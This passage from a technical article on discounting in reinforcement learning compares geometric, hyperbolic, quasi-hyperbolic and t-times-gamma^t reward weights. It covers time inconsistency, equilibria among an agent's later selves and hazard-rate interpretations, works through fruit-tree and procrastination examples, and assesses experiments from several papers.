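A numerical example makes the three responses easier to compare. Suppose quitting costs 1 at step 0 and the cost grows by 30 per cent per step. A smoker who has not quit before step 10 incurs the cost of that step. With the weights 1/(1 + t), where t is the delay from the current step, quitting d steps from now has a weighted cost of 1.3^d/(1 + d) times the current cost. This is 1 for quitting now and 0.65, 0.56, 0.55 and 0.57 for delays of one to four steps, so the best plan is to quit in three steps.

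| Smoker | Pays at step | Cost at that step | Weighted cost seen from step 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committed | 3 | 2.20 | 0.55 |
| Equilibrium | 1 | 1.30 | 0.65 |
| Quits at once | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Naive | 10 | 13.79 | 1.25 |

At every step, the naive smoker plans to quit three steps later, or at step 10 if that is sooner, so it doesn't quit until step 10. By its preferences at step 0, this is worse than quitting at once.

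The equilibrium smoker reasons backwards. At any step from 2 to 9, a smoker who expects to keep smoking until step 10 would rather wait than quit now. At step 1, the weighted penalty for waiting until step 10 is 1.06 times the penalty for quitting now, so the smoker quits. The smoker at step 0 foresees this and waits for the smoker at step 1 to quit.

Commitment gives the best result as judged at step 0, but the agent needs a way to bind its later selves. A person might need a contract, but a program can simply keep using the weights it had at the start, which is the same as anchoring them to the clock. The committed agent is therefore equivalent to the clock-watching agent and has the same drawbacks.

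Without a deadline, a naive agent can postpone a reward forever. Lattimore and Hutter describe a task in which an agent can collect a single reward now or move on to a slightly larger one, with rewards of 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on. An agent that gives full weight to this step and the next and none to later steps always prefers to collect at the next step, so it never collects anything. An agent with γ = 0.9 discounts the first four rewards to 0.5, 0.6, 0.6075 and 0.5832, so it collects the third. The delay-anchored weights t times γ^t can also cause endless postponement. Lattimore and Hutter remark that game-playing programs which search a fixed number of moves ahead also use inconsistent weights, but that this rarely seems to cause problems, presumably because few games have such a reward structure.

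Small inconsistencies in the weights do little harm. Lattimore and Hutter showed that a naive agent's loss, judged from the first step, is limited by the accumulated differences between the weights it uses at different steps. Rounding errors in γ^t and cutting off the weights at a sufficiently distant step therefore matter little.

### Playing against one's later selves

Geometric discounting keeps an agent's plans consistent over time only if the discount factor stays constant. Gan and colleagues study an agent that discounts geometrically at every step but changes its factor between steps. In their example, the agent can have 100 at step 3 or 110 at step 4. At step 0 it uses a factor of 0.95 and values the two at about 85.7 and 89.6, so it plans to wait for the 110. At step 1 its factor has dropped to 0.75 and the values are about 56.3 and 46.4, so it abandons that plan and prefers the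 100.

They treat the agent at each step as a separate player in a game. A subgame perfect equilibrium is a list of policies, one per step, in which no player can do better in any state by changing only its own action. The equilibrium is not always a compromise between what the players would do on their own. In one of their tasks, a first player with a discount factor of 0.1 precedes players with a discount factor of 0.8. If the impatient player controlled the whole task, it would stay in the starting state, while a patient player would move to a second state. In equilibrium, the first player moves to a third state because it would not benefit from staying, given what its successors would do.

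Lattimore and Hutter had proved that an equilibrium always exists, but their proof doesn't show how to find one. Gan and colleagues give a method for factors that converge to a limit. The limit must not be one of the finitely many factors at which policies with different values tie for best. (For the fruit tree, the only such factor is 5/6.) Once the factors are close enough to the limit, all players agree on the same stationary policy. The method then works backwards from that point, choosing each earlier player's best action according to that player's own factor. The resulting policy depends on the step number at first and is stationary afterwards.

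The computation can take a very long time. Gan and colleagues showed that deciding whether some equilibrium starts with a given action is EXPTIME-hard, so no algorithm can solve every case in time polynomial in the length of the task's description. By contrast, an agent with a constant discount factor can find its best policy in polynomial time. The problem remains EXPTIME-hard even if the factor changes only once, from γ to 0 after some step T. This result depends on writing T compactly, because a 30-digit number can specify a game with an astronomical number of players. The hardness disappears if the description must be as long as the game.

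There may also be more than one equilibrium. In the task with the rewards 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on, the agent that looks two steps ahead has two. It collects at odd-numbered steps in one and at even-numbered steps in the other, so it ends up with either 1/2 or 2/3. The first player can pick the better one here, but Lattimore and Hutter regard the difficulty of choosing between equilibria in general as a further reason to use consistent weights. Benthall and Lujan (2026), in *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes*, recall that Krusell and Smith found a continuum of equilibria when they put an inconsistent saver into a standard model of economic growth.

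### Is consistency worth having?

A naive agent with inconsistent weights can be exploited. Suppose an agent with weights 1/(1 + t) owns a claim to 1 at step 365. At step 0 it will pay 0.0002 to exchange this for 1.1 at step 366, since the exchange is worth about 0.00027 to it. At step 365 it will pay almost 0.45 to change back. It then has the claim it started with and has paid twice. An equilibrium agent would foresee the second trade and refuse the first, so this is an argument against naivety more than against the weights.

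One can also question whether the preferences at step 0 should bind anyone later. Gan and colleagues imagine a person who is impatient when young and thinks further ahead with age. If the older self disagrees with the younger one's plans, neither is obviously mistaken. This objection is weaker for an artificial agent whose designer has one objective. If the designer wants to maximize the return from step 0, an agent that departs from the plan is failing at its task.

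Galperti and Strulovici (2013) go further in *The Logical Consistency of Time Inconsistency*, arguing that a decision-maker who is forward-looking in a logically consistent sense must care about overall well-being in all future periods, not only about the momentary satisfaction in each. They conclude that such a person is necessarily time-inconsistent.

A small calculation shows how this can happen. Let well-being today be today's reward, plus 0.45 times tomorrow's well-being, plus 0.45² times the well-being of the day after, and so on. Tomorrow's well-being already includes that of later days, so distant rewards count through several routes. Working through the substitutions gives the weights

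1, 0.45, 0.405, 0.3645, ...

The ratio is 0.45 for the first step and 0.9 for every later one. This person prefers 2 units today to 3 tomorrow, but prefers 3 units in eleven days to 2 in ten. Economists call weights of this form quasi-hyperbolic. Benthall and Lujan credit them to David Laibson, who used them to describe people who especially favor the present.

If today's well-being were only today's reward plus 0.9 times tomorrow's well-being, the weights would be geometric. The dispute is therefore about whether the day after tomorrow should count directly or only through its effect on tomorrow. The second view still takes all later rewards into account, because each day's well-being includes the next day's. It also avoids counting the same reward more than once, so the conclusion that consistency is illogical is hard to accept without the premise about well-being. The question doesn't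 arise for a designer who attaches rewards to events rather than to how an agent feels about its future.

The weaker assumption in the uniqueness proof is that the agent should ignore the clock. Consistency alone permits any positive weights tied to clock time, and only the requirement to ignore the clock rules out all but the geometric ones. The main reason for that requirement is to spare the agent the work of tracking time. It is better justified when the date has no bearing on the task. For example, a thermostat should treat two identical rooms alike in its first week and its tenth year.

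### When the discount depends on the state

The proof also assumes that a weight depends on time alone. Pitis drops this assumption and asks what rational planning requires. The things to be ranked are prospects, each consisting of a starting state and a policy to follow from there, and lotteries over prospects. Pitis assumes that the ranking doesn't depend on the time or on what happened earlier, and then imposes seven axioms:

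1. Asymmetry: an agent that strictly prefers p to q does not also strictly prefer q to p.
2. Negative transitivity: an agent that does not prefer p to q, or q to r, does not prefer p to r.
3. Independence: mixing p and q with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, leaves the preference between them unchanged.
4. Continuity: if p is better than q and q is better than r, some mixture of p and r is better than q and another is worse.
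5. Irrelevance of unrealisable actions: two policies that lead to the same course of events from a given state are equally good there.
6. Dynamic consistency: the agent ranks two ways of continuing the same way before and after it takes the action that leads up to them.
7. Horizon continuity: following a policy for n steps and then switching to another comes as close as one likes in utility to following the first policy for ever, if n is large enough.

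The first four are the classic axioms of expected utility theory, and they guarantee that a numerical utility U represents the agent's preferences. Two such utilities represent the same preferences over lotteries only if one is a constant plus a positive multiple of the other. Now fix a state s and an action a. By dynamic consistency, the utility of continuing with a policy Π ranks policies in the same way just before the action and just after it. The two utilities must therefore be related by

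U(s, a, then Π) = R(s, a) + Γ(s, a) × (average of U(s′, Π) over the next state s′)

This is a Bellman equation in which the constant R(s, a) serves as the reward and the multiplier Γ(s, a) serves as the discount factor. The argument does not require Γ to be the same for all states and actions, or to be below 1 at every step. Horizon continuity requires discounting only in the long run.

Suppose a task alternates between two states, A and B, with a reward of 1 in each, and Γ is 1.5 in A and 0.6 in B. Starting from A, the weights are 1, 1.5, 0.9, 1.35, 0.81 and so on. They rise at every other step, but each round trip multiplies them by 0.9, so the weighted total is finite, at 25 from A and 16 from B. Varying interest rates would have a similar effect. If the rate is −1 per cent in some state of the economy, money due at the next step is worth about 1.01 times as much as money now.

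Earlier axiomatic work by Meyer and by Epstein concluded that the factor can never exceed 1. They considered an agent that repeats the same action in the same state forever, in which case a factor above 1 would make utilities grow without limit. Pitis replies that the agent need not have preferences about sequences that can't occur, such as a chess game in which White plays the same opening pawn move at every turn. In the example above, the agent can't remain in A. Benthall and Lujan report a similar conclusion by Stachurski and Zhang, who require the factor to be below 1 only on average in the long run. Under that condition, Bellman's principle holds and the standard methods for computing an optimal policy converge.

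An agent with such a discount keeps its plan without watching the clock, and Pitis proves that if it has a best policy, it has a stationary one. Geometric weights are still the only ones that allow this when weight depends on delay alone, but here the weight of a later reward also depends on the states and actions along the way. Clock-anchored weights are a case of this kind of discount if the state includes the step number, with w_(n+1)/w_n as the factor at step n.

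An agent with a fixed γ below 1 satisfies all seven axioms, so it isn't irrational. But the axioms don't imply a fixed γ, and a designer who wants one has to also assume that the trade-off between this step and the next is the same everywhere.

Pitis's fixed-γ construction adjusts the rewards until the best policy has its correct value, and it works with any γ below 1. In the example, a γ of 0.9 reproduces the values 25 and 16 if the rewards change from 1 in both states to 10.6 in A and −6.5 in B. The new rewards no longer match those the task gives. They may also rank inferior policies in the wrong order, as on the cliff paths, and a learning agent spends most of its time choosing among such policies. In a complicated task, it may never find the best one.

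## What changes if rewards are weighted by t times γ^t?

Unlike geometric weights, the weights t times γ^t rise before they fall. From step t to step t + 1, the weight is multiplied by γ(t + 1)/t, which exceeds 1 when t is below γ/(1 − γ). For γ = 0.9 this threshold is 9, so the weights grow up to step 9, are equal at steps 9 and 10, and then shrink.

| Step t | γ^t | t γ^t | (t + 1) γ^t |
|---|---|---|---|
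| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1.80 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 1.62 | 2.43 |
| 5 | 0.59 | 2.95 | 3.54 |
| 8 | 0.43 | 3.44 | 3.87 |
| 9 | 0.39 | 3.49 | 3.87 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 3.49 | 3.84 |
| 20 | 0.12 | 2.43 | 2.55 |
| 50 | 0.005 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| Sum of all weights | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| Mean delay | 9 | 19 | 18 |

Multiplying the weights γ^t by t changes their shape and roughly doubles their mean delay. The new mean delay is (1 + γ)/(1 − γ), which is one more than twice the original.

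The weight t·γ^t is zero at step 0, so an agent that holds the potted fruit tree at that step gives no value to the proceeds of selling it immediately. It plants the tree no matter how small γ is, even if the sale would bring a million.

This happens only because the count starts at 0. If the first reward is number 1, the weights are γ, 2γ², 3γ³ and so on. Dividing them all by γ changes no decision and gives 1, 2γ, 3γ² and so on, or (k + 1)γ^k with k counted from 0. When γ = 0.9, the immediate reward gets 1 per cent of the total weight in this milder version, compared with 10 per cent under geometric discounting. If γ is at most 1/2, the milder version's weights never rise.

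### Growing rewards and a derivative

We can read the product t γ^t r_t in two useful ways. One is to treat t as part of the reward, as with the tree whose crop grows by one piece of fruit per step. A piece picked at step 20 then counts as 20 pieces, which the agent discounts by the geometric factor 0.9^20.

The other reading comes from calculus. The derivative of γ^t with respect to γ is t γ^(t−1), so t γ^t is γ times that derivative. Write V0 for the value of a policy under γ^t and V1 for its value under t γ^t. For any fixed policy,

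V1 = γ × dV0/dγ

V1 therefore measures how much a policy's ordinary value changes when γ changes. For the planted tree, V0 rises from 10 at γ = 0.9 to about 10.1 at γ = 0.901. The formula gives the same increase, 90/0.9 × 0.001 = 0.1. Selling the potted tree at once is worth 5 for any γ, so its V1 is zero.

This makes V1 an odd objective on its own. It ranks policies by how much their value would rise if γ were slightly higher, rather than by the value itself.

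### Two values per state

Geometric discounting needs one number per state, and t γ^t needs two. To see why, follow a fixed policy from state s to the next state s′. A reward that is k steps away from s′ is k + 1 steps away from s, so its weight from s is

(k + 1)γ^(k+1) = γ(γ^k + kγ^k)

The two terms in brackets are the weights that V0 and V1 use at s′. The immediate reward has weight zero in V1. This gives a pair of Bellman equations, where E stands for the average over what may happen next:

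V0(s) = E[r + γ V0(s′)]

V1(s) = γ E[V0(s′) + V1(s′)]

For the planted tree with γ = 0.9, the first equation gives V0 = 10. The second becomes V1 = 0.9 × (10 + V1), so V1 = 90, which matches the sum of the weights.

A clock-anchored agent also needs the step number, and *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) defines its value with discounting that starts at time n. For t γ^t, a reward k steps ahead of step n has the weight

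(n + k)γ^(n+k) = γ^n (nγ^k + kγ^k)

The common factor γ^n affects no decision, so the agent at step n maximises

n V0 + V1

At step 0 only V1 matters, and V0 matters more as n grows, so the agent becomes less patient with age. With γ = 0.9, its mean delay is 19 steps at step 0, 14 at step 9, 10 at step 81 and 9.1 at step 891, approaching 9, the mean delay of ordinary geometric discounting. With clock-anchored power weights such as 1/(1 + t)², the agent's horizon instead grows with age.

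In the fruit tree example with γ = 0.8, a geometric agent always sells the potted tree. Under t γ^t, planting has V0 = 4 and V1 = 20, while selling has V0 = 5 and V1 = 0, so an agent that receives the tree at step n compares 4n + 20 with 5n. At step 10 it plants, because 60 is more than 50. At step 30 it sells, because 150 is more than 140. The two options tie at step 20, and from step 21 on the agent sells, as the geometric agent does.

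The same thing happens in every task with finitely many states and actions. An action is γ-optimal if it begins some plan that is best under γ^t. Any other action lowers V0 by at least some fixed amount δ. If all rewards lie between −R and R, then V1 lies between −B and B, where B = Rγ/(1 − γ)². At step n, an action that isn't γ-optimal therefore loses at least nδ through V0 and gains at most 2B through V1. Once n exceeds 2B/δ, the loss is larger than any possible gain, so from then on the agent takes only γ-optimal actions.

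The bound is loose, giving 200 steps for the tree with γ = 0.8 when 20 are enough. But it shows that weighting by t γ^t can change behaviour only for a limited time, unless several actions are γ-optimal in the same state. These actions have the same V0, so the agent picks the plan with the highest V1. Since V1 is proportional to the derivative of V0 with respect to γ, this is the tied plan that would have the highest V0 if γ were slightly higher.

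The best policy is thus eventually stationary, and the agent can compute it backwards. It first solves the geometric problem and settles ties by V1. This gives the policy for all steps after the bound. Writing W_n for the best attainable n V0 + V1, it then works back towards step 0 with

W_n(s) = max over a of [ n r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) W_(n+1)(s′) ]

This is the ordinary Bellman equation with each reward multiplied by the step number, as the first reading of the weights suggests.

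### The effect of reach at equal mean delay

A designer might use t γ^t to make an agent value later rewards more. Suppose an agent must choose at step 0 between a reward of 10 at step 2 and a reward of 15 at step 8.

| Weights | Mean delay | 10 at step 2 | 15 at step 8 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| γ^t, γ = 0.9 | 9 | 8.10 | 6.46 | 10 |
| t γ^t, γ = 0.9 | 19 | 16.20 | 51.66 | 15 |
| γ^t, γ = 0.95 | 19 | 9.03 | 9.95 | 15 |

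The agent's choice reverses between the top two rows because t γ^t makes it look further ahead, which doesn't require a rising shape. Geometric discounting with γ = 0.95 has the same mean delay of 19 and also makes the agent wait.

Comparing the agents in the lower two rows on other choices shows the effect of the shape itself. If they can have a reward of 10 at either step 2 or step 8, the agent with γ = 0.95 takes the earlier reward, as any agent with falling weights would. The agent with t γ^t takes the later one, because step 8 has more than twice the weight of step 2. If the choice is between a reward of 1 at step 10 and a reward of 20 at step 60, the agent with t γ^t is the impatient one. It values the two rewards at 3.49 and 2.16 and takes the 1, while the agent with γ = 0.95 values them at 0.60 and 0.92 and waits for the 20.

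Weighting rewards by t γ^t puts more weight on the middle distance and less on both the present and the far future. With γ = 0.9, the normalised weights are larger than geometric weights with γ = 0.95 from step 7 to step 40 and smaller everywhere else. At step 100 they are only a tenth as large. Their standard deviation is 13.4 steps, compared with 19.5 for the geometric weights.

Few tasks seem to call for weighting rewards by t γ^t. A designer who finds an agent with γ = 0.9 too short-sighted can raise γ. If a delivery is worth more at step 8 than at step 2, the designer can build that difference into the rewards and keep the geometric weights. The designer can also do this for only the rewards that should gain from waiting, whereas the weights t γ^t apply to every reward, including penalties.

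### A reward that the agent never collects

Rising weights cause more trouble if the agent always measures t from the current step. Suppose an agent can collect a single reward of 1 at any step, and collecting it ends the task. Under geometric discounting, the agent collects the reward immediately.

With clock-anchored t γ^t and γ = 0.9, collecting at step n is worth n × 0.9^n, which is largest at steps 9 and 10. The agent waits until step 9 and collects the reward either then or at step 10, because the two are worth the same and waiting longer is worth less.

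A naive agent with delay-anchored weights never collects the reward. At step 0 it gives an immediate reward a weight of zero and plans to collect in 9 or 10 steps. At step 9 the weights start again from w_0, so an immediate reward still has a weight of zero and the best time to collect is still 9 or 10 steps away. Lattimore and Hutter found the same failure with a fixed window of two steps, but their example needed rewards that grow from step to step, while a constant reward is enough here.

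The naive agent can still postpone forever under the milder weights (t + 1)γ^t. With γ = 0.9, it gives the reward a weight of 1 now and 1.8 at the next step, so it always waits. It collects at once only if γ is below 1/2, because the weights then decrease from the start.

An equilibrium agent, which takes its later selves' behaviour into account, can avoid postponing the reward forever. With (t + 1)0.9^t, an immediate reward has a weight of 1, a reward 33 steps away has a weight of 1.05, and one 34 steps away has a weight of 0.97. One equilibrium is to collect at some step m and, failing that, at m + 34, m + 68 and so on. The agent prefers collecting at each of these steps to waiting another 34, and at every step in between it prefers to wait for the next one. Any m from 0 to 33 works, so there are at least 34 equilibria. The agent at step 0 most prefers those with m = 8 and m = 9.

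Delay-anchored t γ^t distorts negative rewards as well as positive ones, because it gives immediate rewards zero weight. *Partial Identifiability* has an example with hyperbolic weights 1/(1 + t), in which the reward is −1 for buying, −16 for exercising, 30 for enjoying the result and 0 for going home. If the first three happen at successive steps, the plan is worth −1 − 8 + 10 = 1 at the start, so the agent buys. At the next step, exercising and then enjoying the result is worth −16 + 15 = −1, so the agent goes home and the purchase is wasted. An agent with delay-anchored t γ^t would exercise at that step because the −16 would have zero weight, but for the same reason it would exercise even if the reward for doing so were −16,000.

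Lamont and colleagues observed procrastination in a simulation, though they used hyperbolic weights rather than t times γ^t. At every step, their agent could take a reward of 4 or spend the step on a path that paid 1,000 after six such steps. Over 200 steps, an agent that always followed the path earned 33,000, and one that always took the small reward earned 792. The hyperbolic agent, with k = 1.8, planned at every step to take the 4 now and start on the path at the next step, so it never started and earned 792.

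The value k = 1.8 is puzzling because an exact planner using it would start at once. With the weights 1/(1 + 1.8t), starting at once makes the 1,000 worth 100, while taking the 4 first gives 4 + 84.7, or 88.7. Lamont and colleagues also report that agents with a larger k were far-sighted and those with a smaller k were not, even though a larger k makes the weights fall faster. The run illustrates procrastination well, but we can't tell from it which hyperbolic weights produce procrastination.

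### Delayed discounts in practice

The most direct test of weights like (t + 1)γ^t is in Jarboui and Akakzia's *Delayed Geometric Discounts* (2022). They wanted agents to give up early rewards for better ones later. One of their examples is a U-shaped maze with a reward of 1 in one arm, 0.9 in the other, and a penalty of −1 for crossing a corridor. Depending on where it starts, an agent with γ = 0.99 may settle for the smaller reward.

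Their weights combine several discount factors, γ_0 to γ_D, where D is the depth. The weight at step t is the sum of all products of t of these factors, with repeats allowed and order ignored. With depth 1, the weight at step 2 is γ_0² + γ_0γ_1 + γ_1². If both factors equal γ, this is 3γ², and the weight at step t is (t + 1)γ^t. Depth 0 is ordinary geometric discounting, and depth 2 with equal factors gives (t + 1)(t + 2)/2 × γ^t. Each additional factor moves the peak of the weights further into the future.

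The value at depth D obeys a recursion that uses all the lower depths. For depth 1, write U for the value under the combined weights and V0 for the geometric value with γ_0:

U(s) = E[r + γ_0 V0(s′) + γ_1 U(s′)]

This looks like an ordinary Bellman equation with discount factor γ_1, except that the agent receives γ_0 V0(s′) on top of the reward. For the planted tree with both factors at 0.9, U = 1 + 9 + 0.9U, so U = 100. When the factors are equal, U is V0 + V1, which a clock-anchored t γ^t agent maximises at step 1.

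For a fixed policy, applying the recursion repeatedly converges to the right values. Finding a good policy is harder. The usual method, policy iteration, evaluates the current policy, switches to any action that looks better in some state, and repeats. Under geometric discounting, each round yields a policy at least as good as the last. Jarboui and Akakzia point out that this guarantee does not hold for stationary policies under their weights, and that the method can cycle among poor policies.

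Such a loop arises in the example with a single reward of 1. With weights (t + 1)0.9^t, the policy "collect now" is worth 1. Waiting one step and then collecting is worth 1.8, so the method switches to "wait". But a stationary policy that waits at one step must wait at every step, so the new policy never collects and is worth 0. Collecting now is better again, so the method switches back. The method loops because it evaluates a single wait, although the new policy repeats that wait forever.

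In this task, the best stationary policy is stochastic. If the agent collects with probability p at every step, its expected return is p/(0.1 + 0.9p)², which peaks at 2.78 when p = 1/9. Collecting at step 8 or 9 would return 3.87, but the agent would need to keep track of the time step. Under geometric discounting, an agent that sees the full state never needs to randomise.

Jarboui and Akakzia offer a second algorithm that does take the time step into account. It relies on a rule for how the agent's objective changes at each step. If the agent starts out maximising a V0 + b U, then at the next step it maximises γ_0(a + b)V0 + γ_1 b U. If the two factors are equal and the agent starts out maximising U alone, its objective after n steps is proportional to n V0 + U, so the weight on V0 grows relative to the weight on U. The algorithm plans the early steps with the changing objective and then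 switches to the best policy for γ_0. The convergence proof requires the factors to differ, so it doesn't cover (t + 1)γ^t, but the bound of 2B/δ derived above can be adapted to that case.

#### The maze experiments

The maze experiments used factors of 0.99, 0.989, 0.988 and so on. The stationary algorithm ran 25 times for each setting, with trajectories of 4,000 steps starting from all possible states. Policies learned at a depth of about 3 earned a higher average reward than those learned with geometric discounting at γ = 0.99. Above a depth of 6 or 7, the algorithm became unstable. Starting from the geometric solution usually helped, although a random start did better in the T-shaped maze at depth 7.

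The clock-using algorithm was more robust, working at depths of 5, 10 and 15 regardless of how it was initialised. Its results improved with more clock-dependent steps, then levelled off. At greater depths it needed fewer of these steps to reach its best performance.

These comparisons don't hold the mean delay of the weights fixed. Combining geometric weights in this way adds their mean delays. The baseline's mean delay is 99 steps, compared with about 347 for the four factors at depth 3 and about 970 for the sixteen factors at depth 15. A fair geometric comparison for depth 3 would use γ = 0.997, which the maze experiment doesn't include. The agents that chose the larger reward may have done so because they looked three times as far ahead.

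Another experiment by Jarboui and Akakzia supports this suspicion. They built a corridor of 2,000 states with a reward of 0.9 at one end, a reward of 1 at the other and a penalty of −1 in the middle. They varied the depth from 0 to 14 and the discount factor γ from 0.9 to within 10^(−14) of 1. At each depth, the best stationary policy reached the better end from every state once γ was above some threshold. This includes depth 0, so ordinary geometric discounting also solves the task if γ is high enough.

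The case for greater depth is then that it reaches the goal with a lower γ, avoiding the numerical problems caused by values very close to 1. This computational argument may be right, but the corridor runs also became numerically unstable at greater depths when γ was too high, so increasing depth has a limit too. These results don't suggest that the rising shape describes the task better.

#### The robotics experiments

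They also tested the method on five simulated robots: Walker2d, Hopper, HalfCheetah, Ant and Humanoid. The baseline was soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm in which one neural network, the critic, estimates values and another, the actor, chooses actions. The algorithm adds a bonus for varied actions. The new version added a second critic for the delayed weights, and it began to get high rewards sooner than the baseline in all five tasks.

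The main text gives the depth as 1 and the appendix gives it as 2, but the appendix lists only two factors, both 0.99, which corresponds to depth 1. If the agent maximised the depth-1 return alone, its weights were (t + 1)0.99^t, with a mean delay of 198 steps. Geometric discounting with the same mean delay would need a factor of about 0.995. Jarboui and Akakzia report no soft actor-critic run with a factor that high, so this comparison, too, changes both the shape of the weights and how far ahead they reach.

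Two other differences make the result harder to interpret. The new agent trained an extra critic, and its value estimates may have been on a different scale. For a constant reward of 1, the geometric value at γ = 0.99 is 100 and the depth-1 value is 10,000. The bonus for varied actions had a coefficient of 0.2 in every run, so unless the values were rescaled, it influenced the new agent much less. This difference alone could change how fast the agent learns.

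In two continuous mazes with rewards of 0.8 and 1, the new agent reached the better reward from more starting positions than soft actor-critic did. The experiments used five random seeds and again did not include a geometrically discounted agent with a longer horizon.

### From one discount factor to another

The link between t γ^t and the derivative of γ^t has a more practical use, even for people who don't want rising weights. *Taylor Expansions of Discount Factors* (Tang, Rowland and colleagues, 2021) starts from a common mismatch between training and scoring. Researchers often train simulated robots with γ = 0.99, which gives a horizon of about 100 steps, but score them on their undiscounted total reward over 1,000 steps. Training with γ = 0.999 would fit the score better, but it rarely works well, perhaps because the estimates become too noisy.

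They therefore approximate the value for a high factor γ′ using values for a lower factor γ. A Taylor expansion estimates a function near a known point from its value and derivatives there. To first order,

V_γ′ ≈ V_γ + (γ′ − γ) × dV_γ/dγ

Since the derivative is V1/γ, the correction is a multiple of the t γ^t value. The approximation gives a reward at step t the weight

γ^t + ((γ′ − γ)/γ) × t γ^t

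For a constant reward of 1 and a move from γ = 0.9 to γ′ = 0.95, the geometric value is 10 and the correction is 0.05/0.9 × 90 = 5. The estimate is 15, while the true value is 20. The second-order term adds 2.5 and the third 1.25, so each order halves the remaining error. In general, an expansion up to order K leaves an error of at most

((γ′ − γ)/(1 − γ))^(K+1) × R/(1 − γ′)

For K = 1 in the example this is 0.25 × 20 = 5, so the bound is exact here.

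An easy way to estimate the first-order correction is to draw a future step at random from a geometric distribution that starts at 1, then multiply V_γ in the state the agent has reached by that step by (γ′ − γ)/(1 − γ). The average of this product equals the correction. For the constant reward, it is 0.5 × 10 = 5. The values of later states serve as rewards in this calculation, as they do in the recursion for U with delayed discounts.

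The formula also explains how the preferences of a clock-anchored t γ^t agent change over time. At step n, the agent maximises n V0 + V1, which is equivalent to maximising V0 + V1/n. This is a first-order approximation to the value under a discount factor of γ(1 + 1/n). With γ = 0.9, the approximated discount factor is therefore 1 at step 9, 0.95 at step 18 and 0.91 at step 90. Before step 9 it is above 1, so the agent prefers to receive the same reward later.

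More terms reduce the systematic error, but each one has to be estimated from data. Tang and colleagues showed this trade-off in a random task with 10 states and 2 actions, moving from γ = 0.2 to γ′ = 0.8 with 10 trajectories. The error kept shrinking as K grew when they used exact calculations, but with sampled estimates it shrank at first and then rose slightly. The best number of terms was smaller when the initial value estimates were noisier.

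#### Tests on simulated robots

They then added the first-order correction to PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a widely used algorithm that improves a policy in small steps. They compared it with plain PPO at γ = 0.99 and γ = 0.999, using five random seeds per task and scoring every agent by its undiscounted total reward. In general, the corrected version learned faster, reached a higher final score or varied less between seeds. Plain PPO generally did worse at γ = 0.999 than at γ = 0.99.

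This is a better comparison than the one in the delayed-discount experiments because it includes a geometric agent with a longer horizon. However, it used the learning rate tuned for the baseline and tested no discount factor between 0.99 and 0.999, where a modest increase might have helped.

The correction was also small, with the agent using a mixture of 99 per cent ordinary estimate and 1 per cent first-order estimate. For a constant reward of 1 and γ′ = 0.999, this mixture raises the exact value from 100 to only 100.9, whereas the true value at 0.999 is 1,000. Tang and colleagues note that the percentage also has to balance the numerical scales of the two estimates, so it doesn't directly measure the influence of the longer horizon. Still, such a small correction makes it hard to say that the agent succeeded because it pursued a longer-horizon objective.

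Results from individual robots suggest that reach mattered in some tasks. On one version of HalfCheetah, a larger share of the correction worked better, and plain PPO also improved there with γ = 0.999. On one version of Ant, as the share grew, performance rose only slightly and then fell.

Another experiment changed how much each step contributes to a policy update. In theory, updates for the discounted return should multiply step t's contribution by γ^t, but most implementations leave this factor out. Tang and colleagues show that in tasks that end, leaving it out yields part of the gradient of the undiscounted total reward. That part accounts for how the policy affects V_γ in each state, but not for how it affects which states the agent visits.

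Their expansion gives weights that start at γ^t for K = 0 and approach (γ′)^t as K grows. With K = 100 and γ′ = 0.999, it generally outperformed standard PPO. They suspect this is because steps near the cut-off at 1,000 contribute less to the score and should count for less. At K = 100, however, the weights are practically the same as 0.999^t over the whole run, falling from 1 to about 0.37. The improvement therefore came from geometric weights that decay slowly, and the t γ^t term on its own contributed little.

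## Can uncertainty about when the task ends supply the weights?

If a task may end at any moment, later rewards count for less because the agent may not receive them. Each reward can then be weighted by the probability that the task lasts long enough to reach it, without assuming a preference for early rewards.

Write w_t for the probability that the task is still running at step t, and r_t for the reward the agent would receive there. The agent gets r_t if the task lasts that long and nothing otherwise. If the agent cannot influence when the task ends, step t contributes w_t times the average of r_t, so

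expected total = w_0 E[r_0] + w_1 E[r_1] + w_2 E[r_2] + ...

The left-hand side is a plain total and the right-hand side is an expected return with weights w_t. For example, if the planted tree dies after one, two or three harvests with equal probability, it yields two pieces of fruit on average. Its weights are 1, 2/3 and 1/3, which also add up to 2.

Mandal, Radanović and colleagues (2023) use this equivalence in both directions in *Online Reinforcement Learning with Uncertain Episode Lengths*. Any weights that start at 1, tend to zero and never increase are the probabilities that some task is still running at each step. That task ends right after step t with probability w_t − w_(t+1). The weights sum to the task's expected number of steps, so their sum is finite exactly when the expected length is finite.

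Discounting and random termination give the same return only on average. If each harvest gives a reward of 1, an immortal tree with γ = 0.9 has a discounted return of exactly 10. A tree that dies with probability 0.1 after each harvest also yields 10 on average, without discounting, but it yields only 1 in a tenth of cases and more than 20 in about an eighth. A risk-averse agent would therefore value the two trees differently.

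### Known and unknown hazards

The hazard rate at step t is the probability that the task ends at the next step, given that it has lasted to step t. In terms of the weights, it is 1 − w_(t+1)/w_t. If the hazard rate is always 1 − γ, the weights are γ^t. A task with a constant hazard rate is memoryless, meaning that after a thousand steps it is as likely to end at the next step as it was at the start.

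The designer may know that the hazard is constant without knowing its size. Suppose γ, the probability of continuing, is fixed for the whole task, and the designer considers every value between 0 and 1 equally likely. The probability of still running at step t is then the average of γ^t over all these values:

∫ γ^t dγ = 1/(1 + t), with γ running from 0 to 1

These are hyperbolic weights. Sozou (1998), in *On hyperbolic discounting and uncertain hazard rates*, found the connection in continuous time, where a constant hazard rate λ gives a survival probability of e^(−λt), so that γ = e^(−λ). He was trying to explain why the short-term preferences of experimental subjects fit a hazard that falls with delay. If the belief about λ has the exponential density (1/k)e^(−λ/k), whose mean is k, the average survival probability is

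∫ (1/k) e^(−λ/k) e^(−λt) dλ = (1/k)/(1/k + t) = 1/(1 + kt)

For k = 1 this is the same belief as before, because γ is uniform when λ has an exponential distribution with mean 1. Other beliefs give other weights. For example, if every λ between 0 and k is equally likely, the weight is (1 − e^(−kt))/(kt). Fedus, Gelada and colleagues (2019) list this case in *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons*.

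### Too much belief near γ = 1

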